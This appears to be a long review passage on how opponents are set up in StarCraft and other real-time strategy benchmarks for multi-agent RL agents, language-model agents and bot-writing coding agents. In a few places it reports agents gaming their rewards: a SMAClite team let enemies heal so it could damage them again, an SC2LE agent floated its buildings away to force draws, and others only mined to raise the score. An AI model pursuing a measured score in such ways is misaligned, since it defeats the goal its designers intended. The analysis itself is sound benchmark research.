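Walking forward and shooting is not a bad plan for the larger army. On 3s_vs_5z, three stalkers that stood still against five zealots would lose quickly. In the unit values listed in *StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later environment based on SMAC, a stalker dies after 10 blows from a zealot, and a zealot after 12 shots from a stalker. Five zealots in contact therefore need about 2.4 seconds to kill a stalker, while three stalkers need about 7.5 seconds to kill a zealot. (This ignores armour and the recovery of shields.)

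Kiting, or retreating between shots, turns the fight in the stalkers' favor. The zealots walk no faster than the stalkers, so the retreating stalkers avoid most of the blows. Zealots on attack-move keep following, whereas a human player would call off the chase or send two of them around the other side. In one of the SMAClite teams, the most damaged stalker also stayed behind the other two, so the zealots reached it last.

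On corridor, six zealots face 24 zerglings, which are fragile but fast and can surround them. The trained zealots formed a line across the passage, and the zerglings piled up in front of it, where only a few could attack at once. The zerglings could have pulled back and waited in the open, but they are scripted to advance.

Other tricks exploit the way enemy units choose targets. On 3s5z, units close to death stepped back, and the enemies turned to healthier units nearby. On bane_vs_bane, the team's zerglings ran away while its banelings went forward and exploded among the enemy units.

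The team on MMM2 also exploited the reward. SMAClite rewards damage and scales the total so that a perfect game should score 20 points, but this team averaged 24.63. It left the enemy medivac alive until last, and sometimes stopped shooting at wounded enemies so that the medivac could heal them and the team could damage them again.

How hard a scripted enemy is to beat depends on the game's code for moving units as well as on the enemy's orders. Michalski and colleagues moved their trained teams from SMAClite to the original SMAC without further training, against the same enemy units with the same order. The average reward fell from 18.1 to 9.33 on 3s_vs_5z. On corridor it fell from 20.25 to 4.48, not much more than the 3.35 that the same team had earned in SMAC at the very start of its training. StarCraft's zerglings were much better than SMAClite's at getting around the line of zealots,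 because StarCraft has better code for moving units in combat.

If the enemy only walks to a fixed point and attacks what it meets, winning 95% of games against a "very difficult" AI shows that the team has learned to beat that one order, not that it has the tactical skill to beat a strong player. Researchers should check what an opponent does before they describe its strength. The Edinburgh test is an easy way to start, since it only involves changing the difficulty setting and seeing whether any score changes. The finding also helps to explain why some of the teams trained by Ellis and colleagues could win knowing only how much time had passed, since the enemy never changes its plan.

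### SMAC-Hard's mixture of scripts

Deng and colleagues had a related complaint. They suspected that teams owed their near-perfect scores on SMAC to the weaknesses of one fixed enemy. The enemy's order was also inconvenient to change, because it sits in the map file and researchers need Blizzard's map editor to get at it. SMAC-Hard offers four things:

- Researchers can write their own scripts for the enemy squad.
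- The program can choose among several scripts at random, so the team doesn't know which one it is facing.
- A second learning team can control the enemy squad, which allows self-play.
- In a "black-box" test, a team trains without ever meeting the new scripts and then has to play against them.

SMAC-Hard keeps the maps and units the same, so it complements SMACv2, which varies the units and starting positions but not the enemy's behaviour.

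Deng and colleagues tested several widely used algorithms and found the mixed scripts substantially harder than the original enemy. In the black-box test, teams had difficulty transferring what they had learned to unfamiliar scripts. Agents trained against a single script in Mini-RTS had failed in the same way.

Some researchers have since adopted the mixed scripts. In *MARPO*, Wu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used them for the main comparison of a new variant of MAPPO. When the variant updates the current decision, it also takes into account the next decision and its results. They report that the variant learns from fewer games than MAPPO.

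*Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* presents S2Q, a method that tracks the second- and third-best joint actions as well as the best, so that a team can switch quickly when its estimates change during training. S2Q won more games than every method it was compared with on three SMAC-Hard maps. On one of them, five marines against six, the agents at first attacked immediately to get easy kills, and later learned to move into a good formation before attacking.

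The paper suggests that S2Q detects differences between the scripts. That is possible, but an average win rate over all the scripts can't confirm it, because a team can raise its average by improving against just one script.

In the paper's headline results, S2Q averaged 73.4% and QMIX 43.9% on "SMAC-Hard+", a set of six of the harder maps from the original SMAC. These maps use the original enemy, not Deng and colleagues' scripts.

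### StarCraft+: an enemy that also learns

Another option is to let a learning algorithm control the enemy. *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022) did this on two SMAC maps, training both teams at the same time. StarCraft+ extends the idea to eight algorithms, including QMIX, and has two modes.

In the paired mode, two algorithms each control a team, and both keep learning for 10 million steps. To make the contest fair, Li and colleagues gave the teams equal armies in mirrored positions and had both see the battlefield as if from the same side. Both teams receive a penalty if neither wins before the time limit, to discourage them from avoiding the fight.

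Every algorithm played every other, and itself, on seven maps with equal armies. DOP, which trains a policy for each agent but combines the agents' values somewhat like QMIX, did best overall. It led on four maps for most of the training, and QMIX led on two. By the end, QMIX and two similar methods had nearly caught up with DOP overall. COMA, an older method that also trains policies directly, did worst. Win rates rose and fell during training as each team adapted to the other.

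None of these scores resembled the near-100% results that are common on SMAC. They couldn't have, because one team's win is the other's loss. If $w_{ij}$ is the share of games that algorithm $i$ wins against algorithm $j$, and $d$ is the average share of draws, then the average over all $n^2$ ordered pairings is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} = \frac{1-d}{2}$$

This is at most 50%, however well the teams play. Li and colleagues report medians over five runs, so this limit holds only roughly for their figures. If all eight algorithms became twice as good at combat, their scores might not change. The paired mode can therefore rank algorithms but not measure progress over time.

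### Five marines against six

Li and colleagues also tried an uneven battle in the paired mode. They gave six marines to COMA, the weakest algorithm, and five to each of the other algorithms it played in turn. Nearly all of those algorithms, including DOP, lost almost every game.

Five marines often beat six when the original scripted enemy controls the six. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions* reports that VDN, a simpler relative of QMIX, won 62.5% of its games on that map, and QPLEX, another relative, won 58.2%. Both were among the algorithms that won almost no games against COMA. The two papers may have trained their teams differently, but a gap this large suggests that the five marines won mostly because the six fight badly under an attack-move order.

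Li and colleagues conclude that current algorithms are extremely sensitive to small differences in troop numbers, and call for new methods to overcome this, but there may be no method that can. Suppose every marine fires all the time and does the same damage. The difference between the squares of the two squads' sizes then stays constant during the battle, so six marines beat five with about $\sqrt{36-25} \approx 3.3$ left standing. Good positioning can improve on this, but only if the other side positions itself worse, and COMA was evidently good enough to prevent that. Li and colleagues themselves write that nine marines cannot beat ten in StarCraft II. If so, the smaller squad should score near zero against a competent opponent.

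### Training against a frozen mixture

In StarCraft+'s mixed mode, the enemy no longer learns. For each game, the program picks the enemy's controller from a pool of nine, made up of the built-in AI and one trained team for each of the eight algorithms. Teams train for 2 million steps, as is usual on SMAC. DOP won about 80% of its games, averaged over ten maps. On the map with five marines against six, no algorithm won more than 50%. COMA and IQL (in which each agent learns on its own) stayed below 40% on some of the larger maps.

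These figures measure performance against the pool that the teams trained on. To test whether the variety helped elsewhere, Li and colleagues had DOP and QMIX teams from the mixed mode play the built-in enemy. On the maps with five marines against six and ten against eleven, the mixed-mode teams learned to win sooner than teams trained only on the built-in enemy. On the easy 8m map, the teams trained only on the built-in enemy won every game, and the mixed-mode teams won slightly fewer. This is a good result for the mixed mode, because the built-in enemy had appeared in only about one in nine of its training games.

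Teams from both modes also beat teams trained only on the built-in enemy more often than not, which fits the results from Mini-RTS and MicroRTS. Teams from the paired mode did slightly better than those from the mixed mode, but paired teams normally train five times as long, which could explain the difference.

### Varied opponents don't always require adaptation

A high average win rate against a pool of opponents doesn't show whether a team has learned to identify each opponent and respond to it, or has found one way of fighting that works against all of them.

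*SLICR* (Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches. It extended SMAC-Hard with enemy teams trained by QMIX, VDN and QTRAN, alongside the built-in AI. The adaptive version of SLICR compresses an agent's observations so far into a short numerical summary of the enemy's strategy. During training, a second network has to reconstruct the enemy's actions and observations from that summary, so the summary has to contain useful information. The non-adaptive version has no summary and learns a single strategy for all opponents. The paper tested both versions against opponents from training and against held-out opponents, which the teams had never met. The figures are medians over ten runs.

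| Map | Adaptive, familiar opponents | Adaptive, held-out opponents | Single strategy, familiar opponents | Single strategy, held-out opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 99% | 89% | 96% | 87% |
| 2s3z | 98% | 98% | 98% | 92% |
| 3s_vs_3z | 100% | 86% | 98% | 87% |

On two maps, both versions scored about 10 points or more lower against held-out opponents than against familiar ones, a drop that would not have shown up in tests against familiar opponents alone. The adaptive version was never more than 6 points ahead, and on 3s_vs_3z it was a point behind against held-out opponents. Leenders and colleagues had found much the same in MicroRTS, where a single set of commands worked nearly as well as a separate set for each opponent.

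Rafieioskouei and colleagues emphasize a much larger gap, between SLICR and LIAM, the method from *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one set of tests on 3s_vs_3z, LIAM won about 40% of games against familiar opponents and almost none against held-out ones. SLICR's lead must come mostly from something other than summarizing its opponents, because LIAM also does that and SLICR did very well without it. The most likely source is SLICR's reward, which the researchers derive from a formal statement of the goal.

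All three maps have small, evenly matched armies, and the pool contains only four kinds of controller. A pool that included one enemy that retreats when the team advances and another that attacks when the team hesitates might force a team to adapt. Its designers would need to show that no single strategy beats every enemy in it.

### A win rate on 2s3z

Variety also makes papers harder to compare. The map 2s3z appears in all of these environments, and a win rate on it can now be against any of the following enemies.

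| Environment | Who controls the enemy squad | Does the enemy learn during the team's training? |
|---|---|---|
| Original SMAC | one attack-move order | no |
| SMAC-Hard, mixed scripts | several hand-written scripts | no |
| StarCraft+, paired mode | another algorithm | yes |
| StarCraft+, mixed mode | eight trained teams and the built-in AI | no |
| SLICR's extension of SMAC-Hard | teams trained by three algorithms, and the built-in AI | no |

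Even within one row, the score depends on the mixture of opponents. A team that beats one script 95% of the time and another 35% of the time scores 65% if the two appear equally often, and 83% if the easier one appears in four games out of five. Learned opponents also vary in strength from one training run to the next. The paired mode has no fixed opponent to publish, since the enemy develops in response to the team it is playing.

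The rules for games that run out of time can also differ. In the 2022 environment, the team with more hit points left wins. StarCraft+ counts the same game as a draw and penalizes both teams, so a team that takes an early lead and then runs away does well only in the 2022 environment.

The original enemy avoids most of these problems, which is probably one reason researchers still use it. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* used it in 2026. A frozen pool seems the best compromise at present, provided its creators release the trained opponents and papers report a separate win rate for each. Readers could then see whether a new method improved against every enemy or only against the one that walks straight ahead.

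## StarCraft II's built-in difficulty levels as a measuring scale

The difficulty setting apparently doesn't change how the enemy fights in a SMAC battle, but in a full game of StarCraft II, where the built-in AI has to run an economy, build a base and raise an army, the higher levels are much harder to beat. Since 2017, researchers have used the AI's ten levels to rate neural networks, hand-written programs, language models and, most recently, programs that language models wrote.

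### Seven fair levels and three that cheat

Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) describe StarCraft II's built-in AI as a set of handcrafted rules. It cheats only at the top three of its ten difficulty levels, by seeing parts of the map that the fog should hide or by receiving extra resources.

The level names below come from *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2023). The rough human equivalents in the last column come from *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (Wu and Hu, 2026). Blizzard, the game's publisher, sorts human players into leagues that rise from Bronze through Silver, Gold, Platinum and Diamond towards Grandmaster.

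| Level | Name | Unfair advantage | Rough human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Very Easy, Easy, Medium | none | Bronze |
| 4 | Hard | none | low Silver |
| 5 | Harder | none | middle Silver |
| 6 | Very Hard | none | high Silver |
| 7 | Elite | none | low Gold |
| 8 | Cheat Vision | sees the map | middle Gold |
| 9 | Cheat Money | extra resources | high Gold |
| 10 | Cheat Insane | extra resources | low Platinum |

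According to *Approximation Models of Combat in StarCraft 2* (2014), each worker of the "insane" AI brought back 40% more minerals per trip than an ordinary worker.

The human equivalents are only estimates. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) cites players who put Elite at Silver or Gold, and says newcomers can usually beat Medium after several hours of practice. *TStarBots* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2018) cites a forum discussion that placed level 10 between Platinum and Diamond, somewhat higher than Wu and Hu place it.

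Researchers like the scale because it comes with the game, so they don't have to write an opponent and can't be accused of writing a weak one. A result such as "beats level 6" is also easy to understand. Vinyals and colleagues point out that the built-in AI plays far better than random, needs little computing power and gives everyone the same baseline. But they warn that its strategies are narrow and easy to exploit because they follow fixed rules.

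A level number also doesn't fully describe the opponent. The built-in AI can play any of the game's three races on any map, and researchers can set its style, such as rushing, building up its economy, or concentrating on aircraft. Two papers that both report results "at level 6" may therefore have used quite different opponents.

### No wins against the easiest level

DeepMind and Blizzard released the StarCraft II Learning Environment (SC2LE) in 2017 so that learning programs could play the game. An agent in SC2LE plays much as a person does. It sees a coarse map of the whole world and a detailed view of the area around a movable camera. It gives orders by choosing a command and clicking on points, which allows roughly 100 million possible actions at each decision.

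Vinyals and colleagues trained agents to play full games as Terrans, the game's human race, against the built-in Terran AI at its easiest level. They used A3C, the algorithm that Tian and colleagues used for Mini-RTS, with three network designs and 100 settings for each. The agents acted about three times per second and trained for 600 million decisions, but none learned to win a game.

Some of these agents received a reward only for the result of the game. The most successful of these learned to lift its buildings off the ground, which Terrans can do, and move them out of the enemy's reach. The built-in AI then had trouble destroying them before the 30-minute limit, when the game counted as a draw.

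Other agents received the running score that the game normally shows after a match. Most of them left their starting workers mining and built nothing. Mining raises the score and losing units lowers it, but turning minerals into a soldier leaves it unchanged. An agent that never learns to win a battle therefore gains nothing by building an army.

### Mini-games that isolate one task

SC2LE also includes seven mini-games, each with its own small map, time limit and score. Vinyals and colleagues compared their agents with a DeepMind game tester, whom they rate as a novice, and with a player from the Grandmaster league. The agent column gives the average score of the best agent across the three designs.

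| Mini-game | Task | Best agent | Novice | Grandmaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoveToBeacon | walk a marine to a marked spot | 26 | 26 | 28 |
| CollectMineralShards | pick up scattered minerals with two marines | 104 | 133 | 177 |
| FindAndDefeatZerglings | search the map for enemies and kill them | 49 | 46 | 61 |
| DefeatRoaches | fight groups of four roaches, starting with nine marines | 101 | 41 | 215 |
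| DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings | fight a mixed group of enemies | 96 | 729 | 727 |
| CollectMineralsAndGas | expand a small economy | 3,978 | 6,880 | 7,566 |
| BuildMarines | build up a base and train marines | 6 | 138 | 133 |

The agents did about as well as the novice at moving, searching and one kind of fighting, but much worse on the two tasks that required running an economy. In CollectMineralsAndGas, only one of the three designs learned to increase its income by training more workers. In BuildMarines, the best trained agent averaged 6 marines, while the best of a set of random networks averaged 8.

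These scores help explain the failure in full games. An agent that can't reliably produce a marine in a mini-game that offers only the necessary actions has little chance of producing one with the full set of actions. Good scores on the other mini-games are a much weaker guide to performance in full games. According to Sun and colleagues, by 2018 DeepMind's agents had reached professional level in a few mini-games but were still far from it in full games.

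### TStarBots and the cheating levels

Sun and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Tencent, made the full game easier to learn by scripting the details. Their learning agent, TStarBot1, has 165 ready-made actions, all for the Zerg, a race of insect-like aliens. For example, to train a soldier called a roach, a player needs a building called a roach warren. The agent decides when to build it, and a script picks a worker and a valid site at random. As in MicroRTS, a mask rules out illegal actions.

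Of the 165 actions, 100 ordered attacks from one zone of the map to another, but the experiments used only three of these. Scripts also controlled the fighting, with each unit firing at the nearest enemy and running away when its health was low. The programmers therefore scripted much of the micromanagement, as in the first Mini-RTS.

TStarBot1 trained against levels 1, 2, 4, 6, 9 and 10 in equal shares and was rewarded only for the result of each game. Training took one to two days on 3,840 processors and one graphics card. The version that used PPO first won at least 75% of its games against level 2 after about 60,000 training games. It reached that rate against level 4 after 500,000, level 6 after 1.6 million, level 9 after 4 million and level 10 after 7 million. The order of these levels therefore matched their difficulty, at least for this agent.

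Sun and colleagues also trained a version with DDQN, an algorithm that learns to estimate the value of each action. Their other program, TStarBot2, followed only hand-written rules. The table gives win rates in Zerg-versus-Zerg games with fog of war on, counting a draw as half a win.

| Agent | Levels 1–4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TStarBot1 (DDQN) | 98–100% | 95.0% | 98.3% | 97.0% | 99.0% | 95.8% | 71.8% |
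| TStarBot1 (PPO) | 100% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 90.0% | 99.0% | 97.0% | 81.0% |
| TStarBot2 | 100% | 100% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 100% | 98.0% | 90.0% |

A player that chose at random among TStarBot1's scripted actions scored 13.3% against level 1 and 0% against every other level. In Mini-RTS, random orders had won about a quarter of games. The scripted actions made learning possible, but they rarely won games without sensible choices about when to use them.

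The PPO agent did 9 points worse against level 7 (Elite) than against level 8, which can see the map. With 200 games against each level, that gap is much too large to be chance. The agent hadn't trained against either level, so familiarity doesn't explain it. The DDQN agent shows hardly any such dip, so Elite was probably awkward for the PPO agent's way of playing rather than harder in general. The order of difficulty can therefore differ between agents.

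TStarBot2 had a near-perfect record against the built-in AI and scored at least as well as either version of TStarBot1 at every level. But in an informal test between the two programs, TStarBot1 always won. It tended to rush with zerglings, and TStarBot2 had no defence against a rush, a weakness that its games against the built-in AI had not revealed.

TStarBot1 also played 11 games against people in the Platinum and Diamond leagues and won 2. If level 10 were as strong as these players, an agent that beats it about 80% of the time should have done much better. It didn't, partly because people adapt. Sun and colleagues report that TStarBot1 lost consistently once an opponent had noticed its preference for rushing. They blame its lack of variety partly on the built-in AI, which uses far fewer strategies than people do.

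### Turning the game into text

Language models brought a new use for the scale, because they could play without any training on the game, provided that someone translated it for them. Ma and colleagues built TextStarCraft II to do this. It works in a loop:

1. A program reads the state of the game and writes it out as text. The text lists the player's resources, units, buildings, research and unfinished work, along with any enemy units and buildings in sight.
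2. Another step, usually a set of rules, shortens the text.
3. After several such observations, the language model receives all the summaries together. It describes the situation, guesses what the enemy is planning and proposes a series of actions.
4. A program searches the reply for the names of known actions and puts them in a queue. If the wording doesn't match exactly, the program looks for the most similar action.
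5. Scripts carry out each action, including where to place a building and which enemies to attack.

Wu and Hu kept the same set of actions for their own agent and list 72 of them, including training a particular unit, constructing a particular building, scouting, attacking and retreating. A model can therefore select an attack, but scripts control how the army fights.

Ma and colleagues had nine models each play 20 games as the Protoss race against a Zerg built-in AI at level 5. GPT-4 won 12, GPT-3.5 won 11 and Claude 2.1 won 3. The best of the smaller models, which were trained further on GPT-3.5's games, won 9. Ma and colleagues write that most of the models defeated level 5, but only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 won more than half of their games, and the rest of that group won at least one.

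The choice of prompt had a large effect. GPT-3.5 played with a simple prompt and with a longer one that required an overview, an analysis of both sides and a plan before each decision.

| Prompt | Level 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 87.5% | 66.7% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Detailed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 8.3% |

The win rate in TextStarCraft II is best understood as a score for the model, prompt and scripts together. The scripts supply the combat skill, but they can't beat level 5 alone, since GPT-3.5 never did so with the simple prompt. The better result also depended on the detailed prompt, which contains the programmers' knowledge of how to think about the game. The win rate can still be used to compare models if everything else stays the same.

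Ma and colleagues acknowledge that relying on scripts for combat may limit the range of strategies. They also tested one of their small trained models against people. It won all 10 games against a beginner, 5 of 10 against a Gold player, and none against a Grandmaster or a professional. Because they tested only one player at each skill level, this calibration is very rough.

### A better score against a harder opponent

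Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SC2Arena and StarEvolve*, wanted language models to control more of the game. In their benchmark, SC2Arena, a model can play all three races and must specify which units act and their targets or coordinates. Their agent, StarEvolve, has a planner, which writes commands such as "build a barracks", and an executor, which turns them into exact orders. Verifiers check the results and send mistakes back for correction.

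Scripts still assign workers to minerals and gas and make units attack the enemy with the lowest health. The verifier's rules also include strategic advice, such as when to build more housing for the army. Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, won 55% of 60 games at the harder of two levels with the planner and verifiers, but one game (1.7%) without them.

An example of the planner's instructions includes the warning "The enemy will start a fierce attack at 03:00", so the model doesn't have to learn this by scouting or losing games. Such advice is useful only against an opponent that follows a schedule, so some of the agent's success comes from people who had studied the built-in AI.

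Shen and colleagues compared StarEvolve with the results of Ma and colleagues, using 20 Protoss-versus-Zerg games at each difficulty level. The fine-tuned version had extra training on selected moves from winning games.

| Agent | "Harder" | "VeryHard" |
|---|---|---|
| StarEvolve, not fine-tuned | 70% | 85% |
| StarEvolve, fine-tuned | 85% | 95% |
| TextStarCraft II with GPT-3.5 | 50% | 8.3% |

Both versions of StarEvolve won more games against the opponent that should have been harder, and the simplest explanation is chance. The first version won 14 games at the supposedly easier level and 17 at the harder one. If the two levels were equally difficult, a gap of at least three games would still appear about a third of the time. A gap at least as large as the second version's, which won 17 and 19, would appear even more often.

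A larger set of games in the same paper supports this explanation. When StarEvolve played each race against an opponent of the same race, for 60 games in all, the first version won 55% at both levels. The fine-tuned version won 71.7% and 73.3%, a difference of one game. The higher level therefore seems to have been neither easier nor noticeably harder for this agent. TStarBot1's dip at level 7 shows that a real reversal is possible, but Shen and colleagues' results aren't another example.

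The lack of a drop is still odd, because GPT-3.5 fell from 50% to 8.3% in one step. One possible reason is that Shen and colleagues used a small, flat map, where the fine-tuned agent's wins took about seven minutes on average. If the built-in AI's higher levels are better mainly at building up over a long game, a quick attack would leave little time for that advantage to matter, though nobody has tested this.

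The borrowed baseline has several problems. Ma and colleagues used large maps from competitive play, where an early attack takes longer to arrive. The papers also number the levels differently. Shen and colleagues call Harder level 6 and VeryHard level 7, while Ma and colleagues and *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) number them 5 and 6. Shen and colleagues say they used the two highest levels that don't cheat, which would be 6 and 7.

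The game's programming interface probably uses different names from its menus. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents*, which takes its names from that interface, lists the fifth level as "Hard" rather than "Harder". If Shen and colleagues' numbers are correct, StarEvolve faced opponents one level stronger than the baseline did, and its advantage is larger than it appears in the table. Researchers could avoid this confusion by reporting each level's number and name, and the software these come from.

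### Replaying a script's victories

Wu and Hu built EpicStar, an agent that uses TextStarCraft II and adds a memory of past games. To fill the memory, they had a rule-based program play 20 games against the built-in AI at levels 6 and 7, and kept the five it won. From these games they stored 4,592 moments, each with the time, the situation and the action taken.

During a new game, EpicStar searches its memory for moments at the same game time, picks those with the most similar units and buildings, and copies the action from the best match. It also occasionally queries a language model for new actions, which it uses when the memory contains no suitable one.

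EpicStar played 40 games at each level, spread evenly over two maps and five styles of opponent. With GPT-4 it played only 20 games, all at level 5, because of the cost. The baseline figures are again from Ma and colleagues.

| Agent and model | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| TextStarCraft II baseline, GPT-3.5 | 55.0% | 8.3% |
| EpicStar, GPT-3.5 | 57.5% | 15.0% |
| TextStarCraft II baseline, GPT-4 | 60.0% | not reported |
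| EpicStar, GPT-4 | 75.0% | not reported |
| EpicStar, GPT-4o mini | 67.5% | 30.0% |
| EpicStar, GPT-4o | 65.0% | 27.5% |

With the same model, the gains are too small to establish that EpicStar is better. GPT-4's improvement from 60% to 75% is three more wins in 20 games. The comparison also isn't entirely fair, because the maps and game version were different and Wu and Hu removed some hard-coded routines from the attack and defence actions. They say they copied the old results to avoid underrating the baseline through a poor reproduction. That is a reasonable worry, but rerunning the baseline on the new maps would have made the comparison more useful.

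Papers that borrow Ma and colleagues' result for GPT-3.5 at level 5 don't all use the same number. Ma and colleagues report 11 wins in 20 games, which Wu and Hu use, and a 50% win rate in the test of prompts, which Shen and colleagues use.

One version of EpicStar requested no new actions and relied only on its memory. As Wu and Hu describe the algorithm, this version does not use a language model to make decisions. It still won 60% of its games at level 5 and 17.5% at level 6, compared with 67.5% and 30% for the full agent with GPT-4o mini. So a program that copied moves from five games played by a script did as well at level 5 as GPT-4 had in the original tests. The language model may have helped at level 6, but the difference is five wins in 40 games.

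The opponent's style mattered too. At level 6, the full agent won 3 of 8 games against the style that builds up its economy and technology before fighting, but only 1 of 8 against rushes and 1 of 8 against timed attacks. It won 7 of 16 games against the other two styles. A different mix of styles could therefore have raised or lowered its score by many points at the same level.

These results are also weak evidence about current language models, because Wu and Hu used models from 2024 or earlier. They logged the games in January and February 2025 and presented the work at a workshop that year.

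### Programs written by coding agents

Newer models have been far more successful at StarCraft II when they write a program to play it for them. In Huang and Xiao's *Compiled Agency* (2026), a coding agent gets a description of the game, a low-level interface and an empty file, but no example program or ready-made library for writing StarCraft bots. It can write code, play unlimited test games and decide when to stop. The finished program then plays 16 games without the language model's help, on maps and random seeds that the agent hasn't seen.

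Each agent developed its program against one difficulty level and took the final test at that level. Claude Fable 5's programs won every game at Harder, 64% at Very Hard and 59% at Elite, but none at the top cheating level. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, had won no games at Elite. In sessions of 16 test games each, GPT-6 Astra's programs won 12, 16 and 16 games in three sessions at Elite, and 16, 5 and 12 in three sessions at the top cheating level.

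Chance alone can't account for a spread from 5 wins to 16, so the three programs differed in strength. The same model with the same instructions can evidently produce a program that always wins or one that usually loses. Results can also get worse during a session. After 12 minutes of one session, Astra had a program that would have won all 16 test games, but it kept making changes and the final version won only 12.

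Huang and Xiao then tested some finished programs at other levels, with six games at each. Astra's best program from the top level won 59 of 60 games across the whole scale. Its programs from Elite, three levels lower, won 0 or 1 of 6 at the top, where the opponent gets extra resources, even though at least one of them had won all 16 of its games at Elite.

The 59 wins are good evidence that the levels form a sensible scale for this program, because its success at the top level carried over to all the lower ones. But all ten levels are settings of the same built-in AI. TStarBot2 also beat every level and then lost to a simple rush, so Astra's program may have weaknesses that the built-in AI doesn't exploit.

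These programs also had to deal with the fog. In one session, the agent noticed that a test game had lasted 46,824 ticks, just short of the 48,000 limit. It reran the game with extra logging and found that its army was supposed to be attacking but was wandering around the map because it had no enemy buildings in memory. The agent added a search routine that divided the map into a grid of points and sent several squads to look for buildings at the same time. The next game took 67% fewer ticks, and the final program won 14 of its 16 test games.

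A win rate alone would have hidden this problem, since the slow game still counted as a win. Tian and colleagues had avoided it in Mini-RTS by telling their agents where the enemy base was. A StarCraft II program has to find the last enemy building itself, because the game doesn't end until it has destroyed every one.

When Huang and Xiao replayed the final programs' test games, 7% had a different result. They attribute this to differences between versions of the game engine, since identical versions gave identical results. A difference of one win in 16 between two papers could therefore come from a software update, which is another reason for care with small samples.

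StarCraft II's scale stops at level 10, which is now too low to compare the best programs. In 2018, TStarBot2 won 90% of its games at that level, but people wrote its rules, and TStarBot1 needed millions of games to learn. Starting from an empty file, Astra can now write a program that wins every test game at level 10. The built-in levels can still separate weaker models and unreliable sessions.

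### Models and people in Beyond All Reason

Language models that choose their own moves during a game are still far from the top of such scales. *RTSGameBench* tests them in Beyond All Reason, an open-source RTS game with larger maps and armies than StarCraft II. The models receive images and text and give new orders once per minute of game time. Fog of war is on in all full games, and the built-in AI plays at one of three difficulty levels. Models played 30 games in each setting, and people played 10 through the same interface.

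RTSGameAgent, the program that connects most of the models to the game, divides the army into groups and lets the model plan several moves ahead for each. It also records earlier events. The table gives win rates for one-on-one games and four-player free-for-alls.

| Player | One-on-one, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Four players, level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, TextStarCraft II's method | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
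| Gemini 3.7 Flash, RTSGameAgent | 100% | 43% | 30% | 20% |
| Grok 4.6, RTSGameAgent | 73% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, RTSGameAgent | 57% | 7% | 0% | 13% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The same Gemini model won 17% or 100% of its games against the weakest opponent, depending on the program around it. As in StarCraft II, the score measures the whole system, not just the model. People won every one-on-one game using the interface, so it doesn't make the game impossible. Their lowest score in any full-game setting was 70%, in four-player games at level 3.

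During each game, *RTSGameBench* also records each player's share of resources gathered and spent, army strength, enemy forces destroyed and map area in view. A value of 0.5 means an equal share. In one-on-one games at level 2, Gemini with RTSGameAgent gathered 0.39 of the resources and had only 0.33 of the vision, yet it won 43% of the time. Its share of the destruction was 0.49, so it made fairly good use of a smaller economy.

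When the researchers removed the images and gave the agent only text, its vision share fell from 0.33 to 0.20 and its win rate from 43% to 20%. The images apparently helped it keep track of the map. Removing its memory also reduced the win rate to 20%, but this hardly affected its resources or vision. Instead, its share of the destruction fell from 0.49 to 0.34.

A good economy and a wide view were not enough to win. At level 1, Grok matched or exceeded Gemini in one-on-one games on resources, army strength and vision, but it built less advanced units and destroyed fewer enemies. The mini-games in *RTSGameBench* show a similar pattern. Grok did slightly better than Gemini at meeting production targets on time. When it had to defend several places against attacks from different directions, it won 80%, 13% and 0% at the three levels, compared with 93%, 60% and 37% for Gemini. By contrast, DeepMind's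 2017 agents could handle some fights but could not manage an economy.

The researchers also checked whether the built-in AI ranked agents correctly. They had each pair of four Gemini-based agents play 20 games, and the resulting ranking matched the order of the agents' scores against the built-in AI. This is reassuring after the two TStarBots, where the built-in levels favoured the program that lost the direct match. But agents that share a model are likely to have similar strengths and weaknesses, so the built-in AI may rank a more varied group less reliably.

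## Generals.io and learning without scripted opponents

Generals.io is a browser game with several thousand players and a public ladder that bots can join. Researchers can test an agent there against people, who vary their plans and learn from their losses, instead of against a built-in AI. The game has an economy and fog of war but only one kind of unit, so training an agent for it takes far less computing power than for StarCraft II. In 2026, an agent trained entirely by playing against itself reached the top of the ladder.

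### Territory, castles and fog

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes the rules of the two-player game. Each player starts with one base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells, and wins by capturing the other player's base. Mountains block about a fifth of the cells. The grid also has 9 to 11 neutral castles, each defended by 40 to 50 units.

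A turn lasts half a second, and both players move at once. A player picks one cell and sends either half of its units or all but one to a neighbouring cell. Opposing units cancel one for one, and the larger army takes the cell with its remaining units. Since a player moves from only one cell per turn, the agent's network needs at most 23 × 23 × 9 = 4,761 outputs, far fewer than StarCraft would need.

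A base or captured castle produces one army unit every two turns, and each plain cell that a player owns gains one unit every 50 turns. A castle therefore produces as much as 25 plain cells, but capturing one with 45 defenders uses up 45 units, which the castle takes 90 turns to replace. Until then, its owner has a smaller army than a player who captured no castles, much as Blue in the opening example was weaker after buying workers.

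Players see only the cells they own and the eight cells around each one, but a public scoreboard shows each player's total cells and units.

### Working out a plan from two totals

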